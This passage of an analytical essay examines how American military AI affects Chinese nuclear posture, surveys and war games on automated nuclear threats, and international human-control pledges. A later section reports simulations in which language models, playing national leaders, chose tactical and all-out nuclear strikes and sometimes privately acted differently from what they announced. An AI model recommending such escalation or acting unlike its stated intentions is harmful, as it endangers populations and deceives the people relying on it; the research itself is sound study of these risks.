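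Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that China fears an American strike on any weapon as soon as it leaves its hiding place or starts to move. 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保*, a Taiwanese account of the review, cites Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who says China has to consider whether the United States might combine AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken China's retaliation.

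Chinese scholars had similar fears well before the current generation of AI. Saalman describes a 2018 report in which Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that AI could upset the nuclear balance just by making retaliation less credible. They wrote that American work on tracking mobile launchers was already worrying China and Russia. Their suggested remedies included attacking and deceiving the enemy's sensors. They also warned that each side's precautions could cause accidental escalation, and that leaders might have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

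Chen and Zhu noted that a state could ease the problem by hardening its silos, and that better reconnaissance might give distrustful governments more reliable information about each other. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University also argued that AI could make early warning more reliable and reduce misjudgements. Chinese writers therefore disagree about AI and nuclear stability along much the same lines as Western ones.

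The similarity comes partly from imitation. Saalman notes that Western writings inform these Chinese analyses, which often discuss American systems in detail. If an American article predicts that AI will expose mobile missiles and 20 Chinese papers cite it, those papers are not 20 independent assessments. Such papers can still affect Chinese policy, because officials may believe a prediction wherever it came from.

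### The 90-second claim

In the review's most widely quoted claim, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research institute, wrote that AI and other technologies could let the United States cut its nuclear decision process "from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less". Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* presents this as a scenario, and neither Clubic nor Stanciuc gives a calculation for the figure.

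A faster American decision would not obviously endanger China. A long-range missile takes roughly 15 to 30 minutes to arrive, which limits how long a president under attack has to respond. AI does not change the flight time, but software that could process a warning in 90 seconds would give the president more time to think. A president planning a surprise attack could take weeks to decide.

Speed would matter most in a hunt for mobile launchers. In the earlier example, a launcher drives at 40 km/h and a missile flies for 20 minutes. If commanders take 30 minutes to approve the strike, the launcher could be anywhere in about 3,500 square km when the missile arrives. If they take 90 seconds, the area falls to about 650 square km. That would help the attacker a great deal, but it is still a large area to cover, and the attacker must first have found the launcher.

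American officers have given the Chinese researchers some reason to expect faster decisions. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate committee that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* quotes Air Force and Space Force officials who express similar hopes but insist that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons. According to 聯合新聞網, China's missile force follows Strategic Command's statements closely. It may therefore interpret American generals' statements about accelerating decisions as war plans, even when they are made to request funding.

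### Chinese warnings about AI errors

Chinese military researchers worry about AI's mistakes as well as its strengths. Two military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, made a related point, saying that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch.

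*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of Chinese military publications, found many such warnings. Some writers worry that an enemy could deceive the PLA's AI with fake signals, maps and videos. Others fear "information cocoons", in which commanders come to look only at what the AI has selected for them. Scholars also warn that AI may make errors no human would, and that its users could miss these errors because they would never think to look for them.

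These concerns give the PLA a reason to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions. But the PLA also distrusts its officers, and has long complained of their "five incapables", which include being unable to judge a situation, decide independently or handle surprises. Wang and colleagues suggest watching whether the PLA turns to advanced AI to make up for these weaknesses. A leadership that doubted both its officers and its AI would probably want to keep nuclear decisions at the top, where the time pressure is worst.

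CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that false AI-generated intelligence about a Chinese ship had led to preparations to intercept it that spring. One incident doesn't show how common such errors are. There are usually hours to check the intelligence before intercepting a ship, but a missile warning would leave only minutes.

### Why military journals say less about escalation

Wang and colleagues, writing for RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked journals and newspapers, published between January 2024 and July 2025. Most of the research focused on using AI to speed up "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Wang and colleagues found little about the risk of escalation, which is surprising given the New York Times review.

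The two reviews probably addressed different questions. Buckley was writing about AI and nuclear weapons, so he had reason to look for papers on that subject. Wang and colleagues surveyed PLA publications on military AI in general. A hundred papers expressing concern could be a large share of the Chinese literature on AI and nuclear weapons but a tiny share of the literature on military AI. Buckley also included civilian work and covered a later period.

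Many of the most explicit warnings come from civilians. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, who work at a law university and at Fudan University in Shanghai, argue in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025) that American military AI makes pre-emptive nuclear strikes and arms races more likely. They advise China to strengthen its own AI-enabled forces while seeking international rules and cooperation with the United States. In the summary of their argument, they don't recommend changing launch policy.

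Wang and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the military journals don't discuss escalation. PLA researchers may not be interested in it or may not appreciate the danger, they may discuss it only in classified publications, or they may leave it to civilian specialists. If they are discussing it in classified publications, the open literature understates how much the PLA worries. The journals do sometimes cover the effects of American AI on war. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, for example, warned that autonomous weapons would make a "hegemonic country" more willing to intervene abroad.

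Open writings are still useful. In ChinaTalk's *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the political scientist Fiona Cunningham explains that the PLA has to teach its own officers, and that a state has to reveal something about its forces to deter anyone. But she says outside researchers cannot learn China's war plans or what its leaders were thinking when they made a decision. A paper by two Academy researchers shows that the PLA tolerates an idea, but the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, may not have adopted it.

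There is much less official evidence. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) notes that the review contains no official statement from Beijing and doesn't demonstrate that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, which the technical studies mostly doubt. In July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, chaired a meeting on military uses of AI, but no public document records that he changed China's nuclear forces because of AI.

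### Warheads, silos and a submarine test

China's forces are easier to verify than its leaders' beliefs. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, March 2025) found that China's nuclear modernisation had accelerated and expanded, and estimated its arsenal at about 600 warheads. By November 2026, Kristensen and Korda's organisation, the Federation of American Scientists, estimated about 620. The Pentagon expects about 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each deploy around 1,800 and have thousands more in storage.

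China has also built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts. 聯合新聞網 describes them as an attempt to make it harder for the United States to know where China's missiles are. Outsiders can't easily tell which silos hold missiles, though the silos themselves are easy to find. Civilian researchers identified the largest fields in 2021 using commercial satellite images. In December 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had loaded more than 100 of the silos.

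Suppose 100 silos are full and an attacker cannot tell which. If it aims two warheads at every silo, it needs 640 warheads, more than a third of what the United States deploys, to destroy 100 missiles. AI that could identify the full silos, perhaps by studying years of images of lorries and maintenance crews, would reduce the number to 200 warheads. The silos therefore protect China fairly well against software that is good at finding mobile launchers, but less well if the software can also tell which silos are empty.

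In July 2026 China test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. Longer-range missiles let Chinese submarines threaten the United States from their bastions near home, which would be a sensible reaction to better American tracking. But submarine-launched missiles take many years to develop, so China must have started work on this one long before anyone could have known what AI would be able to do in 2026.

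### The move towards launch on warning

Missiles in silos can't be hidden, so they are most useful to a state that can launch them before an attack lands. According to a Carnegie Endowment report (2024), China is increasingly interested in launch under attack, a new posture for the country. The Pentagon uses the Chinese term "early warning counterstrike" for much the same posture.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Saalman reports that China is thought to be developing early-warning satellites and long-range radars. She also cites an American study which found that nuclear orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to launch units, bypassing regional commands, so that missiles could be launched quickly. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities its nuclear forces need.

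In December 2025 Marshall Billingslea, a former American arms control envoy, told the Senate that China was moving to a launch-on-warning posture that could create "a hair trigger kind of environment", according to Lokmat Times' *US Senate sounds alarm on China’s nuclear surge, AI war risks* (2025). He may be right that China is moving that way, but the public evidence, which concerns equipment and training, doesn't establish how many Chinese missiles are ready to fire on an ordinary day or what evidence of an attack Chinese leaders would require before launching.

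The same white paper repeats China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese planners can argue that launch on warning keeps that promise, because the enemy has already fired. But if China launched on a false alarm, it would break the promise and start a nuclear war while believing it was retaliating.

China's move toward launch on warning is its closest match to the prediction that a state worried about its second strike will adopt a riskier posture. But the idea is older than the fear of AI. The Academy of Military Science discussed it in the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook for officers, when the academy had more reason to worry about accurate American missiles than about machine learning.

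### Whether fear of AI explains the build-up

Fear of AI is unlikely to have started China's nuclear expansion, though an early fear of it could have contributed to the later decision to build large silo fields. Xi began the expansion about ten years ago, according to 聯合新聞網. That was slightly before the Pentagon launched Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, in 2017, and before Chen and Zhu wrote about the tracking of mobile launchers in 2018. It was well before ChatGPT made large language models widely known in late 2022. China started building the silo fields around 2020.

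Published estimates of China's arsenal also show no sign of a sudden reaction to AI. If fear of AI were now the main cause of the buildup, the arsenal might be expected to grow faster as AI improved. The estimates instead suggest slower growth, with a rise of only about 20 warheads between March 2025 and November 2026. China would have to add nearly 100 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030. The estimates are too rough to prove that production has slowed, and even a worried government could not speed up production at will, because it depends on reactors and factories.

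There are at least four other explanations, and each accounts for some features of the build-up better than others.

| Explanation | What it explains well | What it explains less well |
|---|---|---|
| **American missile defence** | More warheads, and weapons that fly around defences | Early-warning satellites and radars |
| **Conventional precision weapons** | Many silos, and plans to launch quickly | Weapons that fly around defences |
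| **Status** | An arsenal closer in size to those of the United States and Russia | The choice of particular weapons |
| **Taiwan** | Nuclear growth alongside a wider military build-up | Why the smaller arsenal was not enough to deter American nuclear use |
| **American AI** | Recent interest in deceiving AI-enabled sensors | Why the expansion began when it did |

China's statements and weapons show its concern about missile defence most clearly. Chinese officials have complained about missile defence for decades. In August 2021 China tested a glide vehicle that travelled part of the way through low orbit, a route that would help it avoid defences facing the usual paths of ballistic missiles. The PLA's Rocket Force, which controls most Chinese nuclear missiles, is also studying how AI could help with the older problem of getting its missiles past defences.

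Conventional precision weapons are the strongest alternative to the AI explanation. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese experts have long feared that such weapons could threaten the country's nuclear forces. In 2018 Zhang Yan, a scholar at China's National Defense University, wrote that advances in guidance and information networks since the Cold War had made this possible. AI adds to that fear by making it easier to find targets for existing weapons. Treating the two as separate causes would therefore be artificial, and Chinese planners probably don't separate them.

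Two of China's motives for a larger arsenal, status and Taiwan, reflect its ambitions as well as its fears. In December 2012, within weeks of becoming party leader, Xi told the missile force that it was a strategic support for China's standing as a major power. A larger arsenal might also make the United States more cautious about defending Taiwan, or about threatening nuclear use if it were losing a war there. China would have wanted more warheads for either reason even without modern AI.

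I think AI has given China another reason to continue a build-up that it started for other reasons. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that fear of American AI might make China less willing to accept an arms control limit on its arsenal. If China no longer trusted its mobile launchers to stay hidden, a limit it once found tolerable might seem reckless.

### How the United States has responded

American officials have treated the Chinese build-up as a threat, but America has not yet matched it. Schneider wrote in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (July 2026) that the United States had taken no action to increase its deployed nuclear weapons, and that extra money had mainly kept the replacements for its ageing systems from slipping further behind schedule. Schneider is alarmed by China's forces and has no obvious reason to play down the American response.

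He names one exception, a large increase in funding to build the B-21 stealth bomber faster. Chinese planners could reasonably dislike this, because a bomber designed to get through air defences might attack from much closer than a missile base in North America, which would shorten the flight time that protects mobile launchers. The United States also has ordinary reasons to want the aircraft. Its older bombers are wearing out, and it ordered the B-21 in 2015, before anyone outside China had seen the new silo fields.

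Golden Dome, which is meant to counter attacks by major powers, and the US Air Force's declared interest in tracking mobile missiles give Chinese researchers firmer grounds for concern. Together with General Cotton's plans for faster decisions, these include most of what Sun listed. They show that the United States wants some of the capabilities China fears, but not that it has them or intends to strike first. Much of the American effort would look the same if its only purpose were to defend against China's growing arsenal.

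Some Americans also suspect China's intentions. Billingslea told the Senate that he believed China wanted to surpass the United States and could match its number of deployed strategic nuclear weapons by 2035. He also warned that AI not fully under human control "could cause real problems" in a force that launched on warning. China may have turned to launch on warning to protect itself against a surprise attack, but his testimony presented it as a danger to Americans.

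The Washington Times (2024) reported in August that China's refusal to accept limits on AI in nuclear weapons had raised concerns that it might be considering an automated system like Russia's Perimeter. The newspaper offered no direct evidence of such a system, and three months later Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chinese officials had argued that even discussing these systems with the United States would undermine deterrence, so American analysts had to infer China's plans from its refusal to discuss them.

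## Experiments with surveys, war games and language models

No leader is publicly known to have faced a nuclear threat that a computer would carry out, so researchers cannot judge from history how well such a threat would work. They can instead describe one to people, change one detail and compare their answers. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) did this with British members of parliament (MPs) and the British public in *Out of the Loop*.

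### An automated threat over Estonia

In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, but does not mention nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a second version, in which he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against those forces.

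In one version of this explicit threat, Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other, Russia's AI would launch as soon as early-warning systems detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that the order was real and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on.

Schwartz and Horowitz measured the threat's credibility by asking respondents how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the threat. They measured its effectiveness by asking whether respondents would support ignoring it.

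The first study, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public, about half of whom read each form of the explicit threat. Automation raised participants' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed defying Putin from 10.9 to 20 per cent.

The wording probably contributed to this result, because one sentence stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. A real system might include an override, so Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and repeated the study in February 2024 with about 1,060 people. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

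The third study used the milder wording with 117 MPs in October 2024. Each MP read both forms of the explicit threat, in random order.

| MPs' average answers | Ambiguous threat | Explicit, Putin decides | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying the threat (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

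The MPs thought nuclear use was almost equally likely whether the threat was automated or human-controlled. But support for defying the threat was about 9 percentage points lower when it was automated, a difference of about ten people in the sample of 117.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why the MPs backed away from an automated threat they found no more believable than a human-controlled one. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and may have wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that backing down from an unprecedented automated threat would be easier to justify to voters. The study did not test either explanation.

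Most of the effect on MPs came from the explicit nuclear threat itself, which raised their opposition to defiance by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale. Automation added another 0.18 points.

Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. In the first study, they led the public to see Russia as more dangerous, and made people more willing to increase defence spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. The security dilemma predicts this kind of reaction. Automating the threat did not significantly increase these effects, perhaps because opinions were already close to the ends of the scales. It did raise the public's estimate of the chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points, but had no significant effect on the MPs' estimate.

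### What a weaker state could gain

Suppose that automating a nuclear threat makes the rival 9 percentage points more likely to back down. A state that expects to win without nuclear weapons has little use for that advantage, but one that expects to lose might accept a serious risk to get it. If an accidental nuclear war would be 100 times as bad for the state as losing the dispute, automation is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of such a war by less than 0.09 percentage points.

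Now suppose that losing the dispute would mean conquest, which the leaders consider half as bad as nuclear war. They could accept an added risk of up to 4.5 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and a shift in MPs' opinions would not necessarily change what a government did. Still, the example shows why the same small advantage could tempt a state whose army was collapsing but not a stronger one.

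*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists several obstacles to using this advantage. A state would be unlikely to show a rival its launch software, because the rival might find a weakness in it. If automated threats work, a state also has a reason to pretend that it has automated its forces. Announcing the automation publicly would put the leader's reputation at stake, and a rival's spies might confirm the claim. But if a state were caught bluffing, rivals would be less likely to believe its next threat.

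They suggest that a rival might back down even if it thought there was only a reasonable chance that the system was real. The experiment did not test this, because every respondent who read the automated version was told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was real. The results are therefore probably closer to the largest effect automation could have than to the effect a lagging state should expect.

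The scenario also has Russia making the threat in support of an invasion. Many scholars think nuclear threats are least believable when a state uses them to take something, and more believable when it is defending itself. A lagging state's threat to use nuclear weapons only if its own territory was about to fall might already be fairly believable, so automation would add less credibility.

### Players with a weakness in their own command system

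The survey asked people how they would respond to a state that had already automated its forces. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider and her colleagues Schechter and Shaffer used a war game to test whether players who feared for their own nuclear forces would choose automation themselves. The game had 580 players in 115 teams. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, though only 16 per cent claimed nuclear expertise.

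Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first crisis, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and announced that it had taken control there. In the second, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each crisis, but no opponent responded to it.

The teams differed only in their cyber position. Some had a way to hack the neighbour's nuclear command system, which would probably stop the neighbour from launching for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the neighbour could do the same to them. Others were in both situations, or neither.

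| Team's cyber position | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | None |
| Neither | 28% | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, only teams with the cyber weapon did, and teams with only a weakness were the least likely to put their forces on alert. Among players on teams with only a weakness, 60 per cent said it made them more restrained about nuclear use in the first crisis, and 48 per cent said so in the second. Some said this was because they doubted their weapons would work.

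This is evidence against the idea that a state which fears for its nuclear command will rush to use its weapons first, but it doesn't rule out a small risk. The 115 teams were divided into four groups of fewer than about 30 each. If each vulnerable team had a 5 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons, there would still be about a 24 per cent chance that no team in a group of 28 used them.

The vulnerable teams were less cautious about who could launch. Schneider and colleagues report that many of them used pre-delegation or automation to make sure they could retaliate, although they give no count in the published article. One team ordered lower-level commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about the order. Under that order, a hacker who disabled the command system could have started a nuclear war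 even if no one had launched a nuclear attack.

Another team, which had no cyber weapon, planned to announce that every nuclear site could launch on its own authority if the country came under nuclear attack or lost the war. This plan combines pre-delegation with something close to asymmetric escalation. The players adopted it in a three-hour game and did not have to train officers, test equipment or worry about a coup.

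Teams with an advantage were more aggressive. In the second crisis, 82 per cent of teams with only the cyber weapon used it, as did 92 per cent of teams that also had a weakness. More than 30 per cent of teams without such a weapon included one in their plans. Many players thought a cyberattack was less likely to escalate the crisis because it was covert.

Hacking the neighbour's command system also encouraged some teams to plan air or naval strikes on the neighbour's nuclear forces while the neighbour could not launch them. In the second crisis, 43 teams planned counterforce campaigns, and 19 of them combined the cyber weapon with attacks by other forces. Only four planned to use other forces alone.

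Players with the weapon and players with the weakness received almost identical warnings about how uncertain the effects were. Those with the weapon tended to trust it, while those with the weakness tended to hold back. If governments react the same way to AI, a leading state's confidence that it can disable a rival's missiles may be a more immediate danger than the rival's fear of losing them. That fear could still lead the rival to loosen its launch rules.

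The countries were equal except for the cyber weapon and the weakness, so the game did not show how a generally weaker state would behave. In a survey, at least 40 per cent of players said they would have used more cyber operations against either a stronger or a weaker opponent. Jacquelyn Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, still describes expert views on when cyber operations make nuclear crises less stable as full of contradictions.

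A 2020 RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, describes a war game with AI-enabled conventional forces in an East Asian crisis. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. This suggests that conventional forces could draw a lagging state into a nuclear crisis before its leaders had changed their nuclear launch rules. A single game can show that this is possible, but it can't establish how often it would happen.

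### Language models as nuclear leaders

Researchers have also replaced the human players with large language models. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Those models are now obsolete. Payne (2026) ran a longer and more complicated simulation with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*.

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran war games with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on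 cities.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Claude did so in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. There were only three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament. Gemini chose one deliberately. The other two happened when the simulation's random accidents turned less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out attacks.

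No model made a concession, even a symbolic one. The most conciliatory move any of them chose was a return to the positions held before the crisis, which made up 6.9 per cent of all moves. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

### What the weaker and losing sides did

The two countries in Payne's simulation were unequal in military strength, but not in AI. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, but only 16 army divisions. State Beta had 140 divisions but only 347 warheads. Its warheads were also less likely to survive an attack, and its command system was vulnerable. Beta was therefore more like a state that fears for its nuclear forces, and Alpha more like one that fears conventional defeat.

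Payne does not report how often each country used nuclear weapons. Alpha won 10 of the 18 games between different models, but it was the aggressor in every game, so its results can't be attributed to conventional weakness alone. Ten wins is also close to the result expected by chance, since a fair coin tossed 18 times gives at least ten heads about 41 per cent of the time.

Payne does describe what the models did when they were losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and lost all four against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. In one of these, two countries competed for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory after 15 turns would get them all. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won with a limited nuclear strike.

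A lagging state might see a rival's progress in AI as a similar deadline, after which its missiles would no longer protect it. The games with deadlines are the closest the simulation comes to preventive war, and they suggest that a government should not trust an AI adviser just because it seemed cautious in a slower crisis. But these games also had different stories and stakes from the others, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

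### Rules that reward escalation

The simulation gave the models strong reasons to escalate. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and it gained more when the difference between the two actions was larger. A side that gained enough territory won outright. Nuclear strikes destroyed forces on both sides, but the winner lost no points for the dead or the ruined cities. The game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn.

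Threats to destroy cities also gained much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne intended this rule to preserve the distinction between threatening nuclear use and carrying it out. The rule also gives a state a reason to launch a smaller nuclear strike first, because its threats to destroy cities would then gain more territory. The models had access to the results of earlier moves but not to the numerical value of each option.

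Some of the instructions pushed in the same direction. One scenario said whichever side struck first would "likely survive and dominate", and that failing to act meant certain destruction. Another mentioned the nuclear taboo and then said all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation.

Payne also reports that, in every game about a rising power, the models reasoned that they had to act before an opportunity passed. He treats this as strong support for theories of preventive war. But Claude's explanations refer to an instruction that "this opportunity may not come again", so the model may only have been following that instruction.

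The game's design made accidents common. Each action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more extreme than the model intended. If both sides took such actions for ten turns, with a 10 per cent risk each time, there would be an 88 per cent chance of at least one accident. Payne found accidents in 86 per cent of games, a rate that reflects the settings more than the models' behaviour.

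The rules did not make escalation inevitable, though. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute about alliances, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use in the game's 40 turns. Claude used a nuclear threat or strike in the same kind of dispute. The models therefore had different tendencies, even if the rules exaggerated them.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) covers a wider range of decisions, including proliferation and arms control as well as escalation.

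### People and models compared

People seem much more reluctant than language models to use nuclear weapons. In the second crisis of the cyber war game, 9 per cent of teams used them. In Payne's simulation, models played a national leader 42 times and used nuclear weapons in about 76 per cent of those cases.

Part of this difference arises because the human teams had fewer chances to use nuclear weapons. They wrote a single plan for that crisis, while the simulation's deadline games lasted about 11 turns on average. If a team had a 9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 11 independent turns, it would use them at least once about 65 per cent of the time. People who refused once would probably refuse again, so 65 per cent is too high for them, but the raw figures still exaggerate the gap.

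In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving national security experts and language models the same crisis, a confrontation between the United States and China. They found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts. This result also comes from older models, but it supports Payne's warning that models may not share human inhibitions about nuclear weapons. A simulation played by models is therefore better evidence of what an AI adviser might recommend than of what a government would do.

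The human studies are also limited because participants did not face the consequences of their choices. MPs answering a survey did not risk the destruction of London, nor did players who pre-delegated launch authority in a game have to live under that arrangement. Most participants came from the United States and Britain. None of the studies asked Russian, Pakistani or North Korean leaders what they would do if they fell behind in AI, and Americans playing a vulnerable country may be poor substitutes for them.

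The experiments all show that pressure can make riskier nuclear policies look attractive, but their results differ on who is likely to use nuclear weapons first. In the war game, teams with a cyber advantage used them first, while vulnerable teams held back. In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2 became most dangerous when it was about to lose. Responses to threats also differed. Some people in the British survey backed down from an automated threat, whereas Payne's models usually answered nuclear threats with more force.

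Vulnerable teams in the war game and GPT-5.2 were weak in different ways, which may explain part of the conflict between their results. The teams doubted that their nuclear weapons would work, which gave them a reason not to start a nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had working weapons but was losing territory, and a nuclear strike could still change the outcome. A state that thinks a rival's AI has compromised its nuclear forces might therefore loosen its launch rules without wanting to fire first. A state that trusts its nuclear weapons but is losing a conventional war might be more willing to use them.

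## What agreements have been reached and what they leave out

Rivals could ease the security dilemma by limiting the sensors, weapons and launch plans that make them fear each other. So far, most nuclear-armed states have made the easier promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

### The 2024 statement and similar promises

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed no joint document, but each government published an account of the meeting that includes those words. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) adds that the leaders wanted to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) does not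 include this statement.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. He called it a basic principle to build on and distinguished it from arms control, which concerns how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them. He did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons, and he had no assurance that the next administration would implement the agreement.

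Other nuclear-armed states have made similar promises. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements from seven of the nine.

| State | What it has said |
|---|---|
| **United States** | It will keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (May 2026) |
| **United Kingdom and France** | They will keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (2022, with the United States) |
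| **Russia** | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role, under strict oversight by the top leadership (2026) |
| **China** | Humans must take ultimate responsibility, and weapons must stay under human control (November 2025) |
| **India** | Decisions on nuclear weapons will remain under human control (February 2026) |
| **Pakistan** | It supports meaningful human control over nuclear use and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it |

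Israel and North Korea are missing from the list. North Korea's absence matters more, because its 2022 law requires an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system.

The American, British and French wording is broader than the US-China statement because it covers the information leaders receive as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it does not specify how much of that information AI may select or interpret.

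The UN General Assembly has passed non-binding resolutions on the subject. Governments submitted their views after resolution 79/239, which dealt with military AI in general. Russia opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal definition. A 2025 resolution called for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States and Russia both voted against it, although both say they accept the principle.

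### Washington and Shenzhen in 2026

The Trump administration and China have since set up a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in New York before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Bessent wanted an "incident line" and shared protocols for critical threats. According to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*, these threats included uncontrollable AI agents and non-state groups with cyber or biological weapons.

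The White House fact sheet on the Trump-Xi summit announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the administration calls AI "super intelligence") and a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two powers had a responsibility to develop AI that stays under human control, as ABC Color's *Canciller chino ve en la visita de Xi a Washington* (2026) reports. Neither account links the dialogue to nuclear weapons.

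Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He also said the leaders had discussed nuclear weapons (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). China's state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. This describes Xi's position on AI in general and does not mention a military agreement.

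Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but the White House did not answer a request for more detail. The public evidence of a new military commitment therefore comes mainly from one interview with Bessent. These accounts contain no mention of Trump and Xi renewing the 2024 statement or discussing AI in nuclear forces.

Vladimir Putin joined them later that day for the first meeting of all three leaders. Their declaration repeated the 1985 American-Soviet statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but the full text published by the Greek news site Newsbomb does not mention AI. Different national versions probably don't explain the discrepancy, since *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace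 declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) found that they differed mainly in the order of the names.

The declaration set no date for the nuclear dialogue. Putin acknowledged that its goals were not ambitious and said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### What human control leaves untouched

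A leading state could keep all these promises and still frighten a lagging one. Chinese researchers fear software that could search for missile trucks, guide conventional weapons to them and assign interceptors to any missiles that survived, and none of these tasks involves deciding to use a nuclear weapon.

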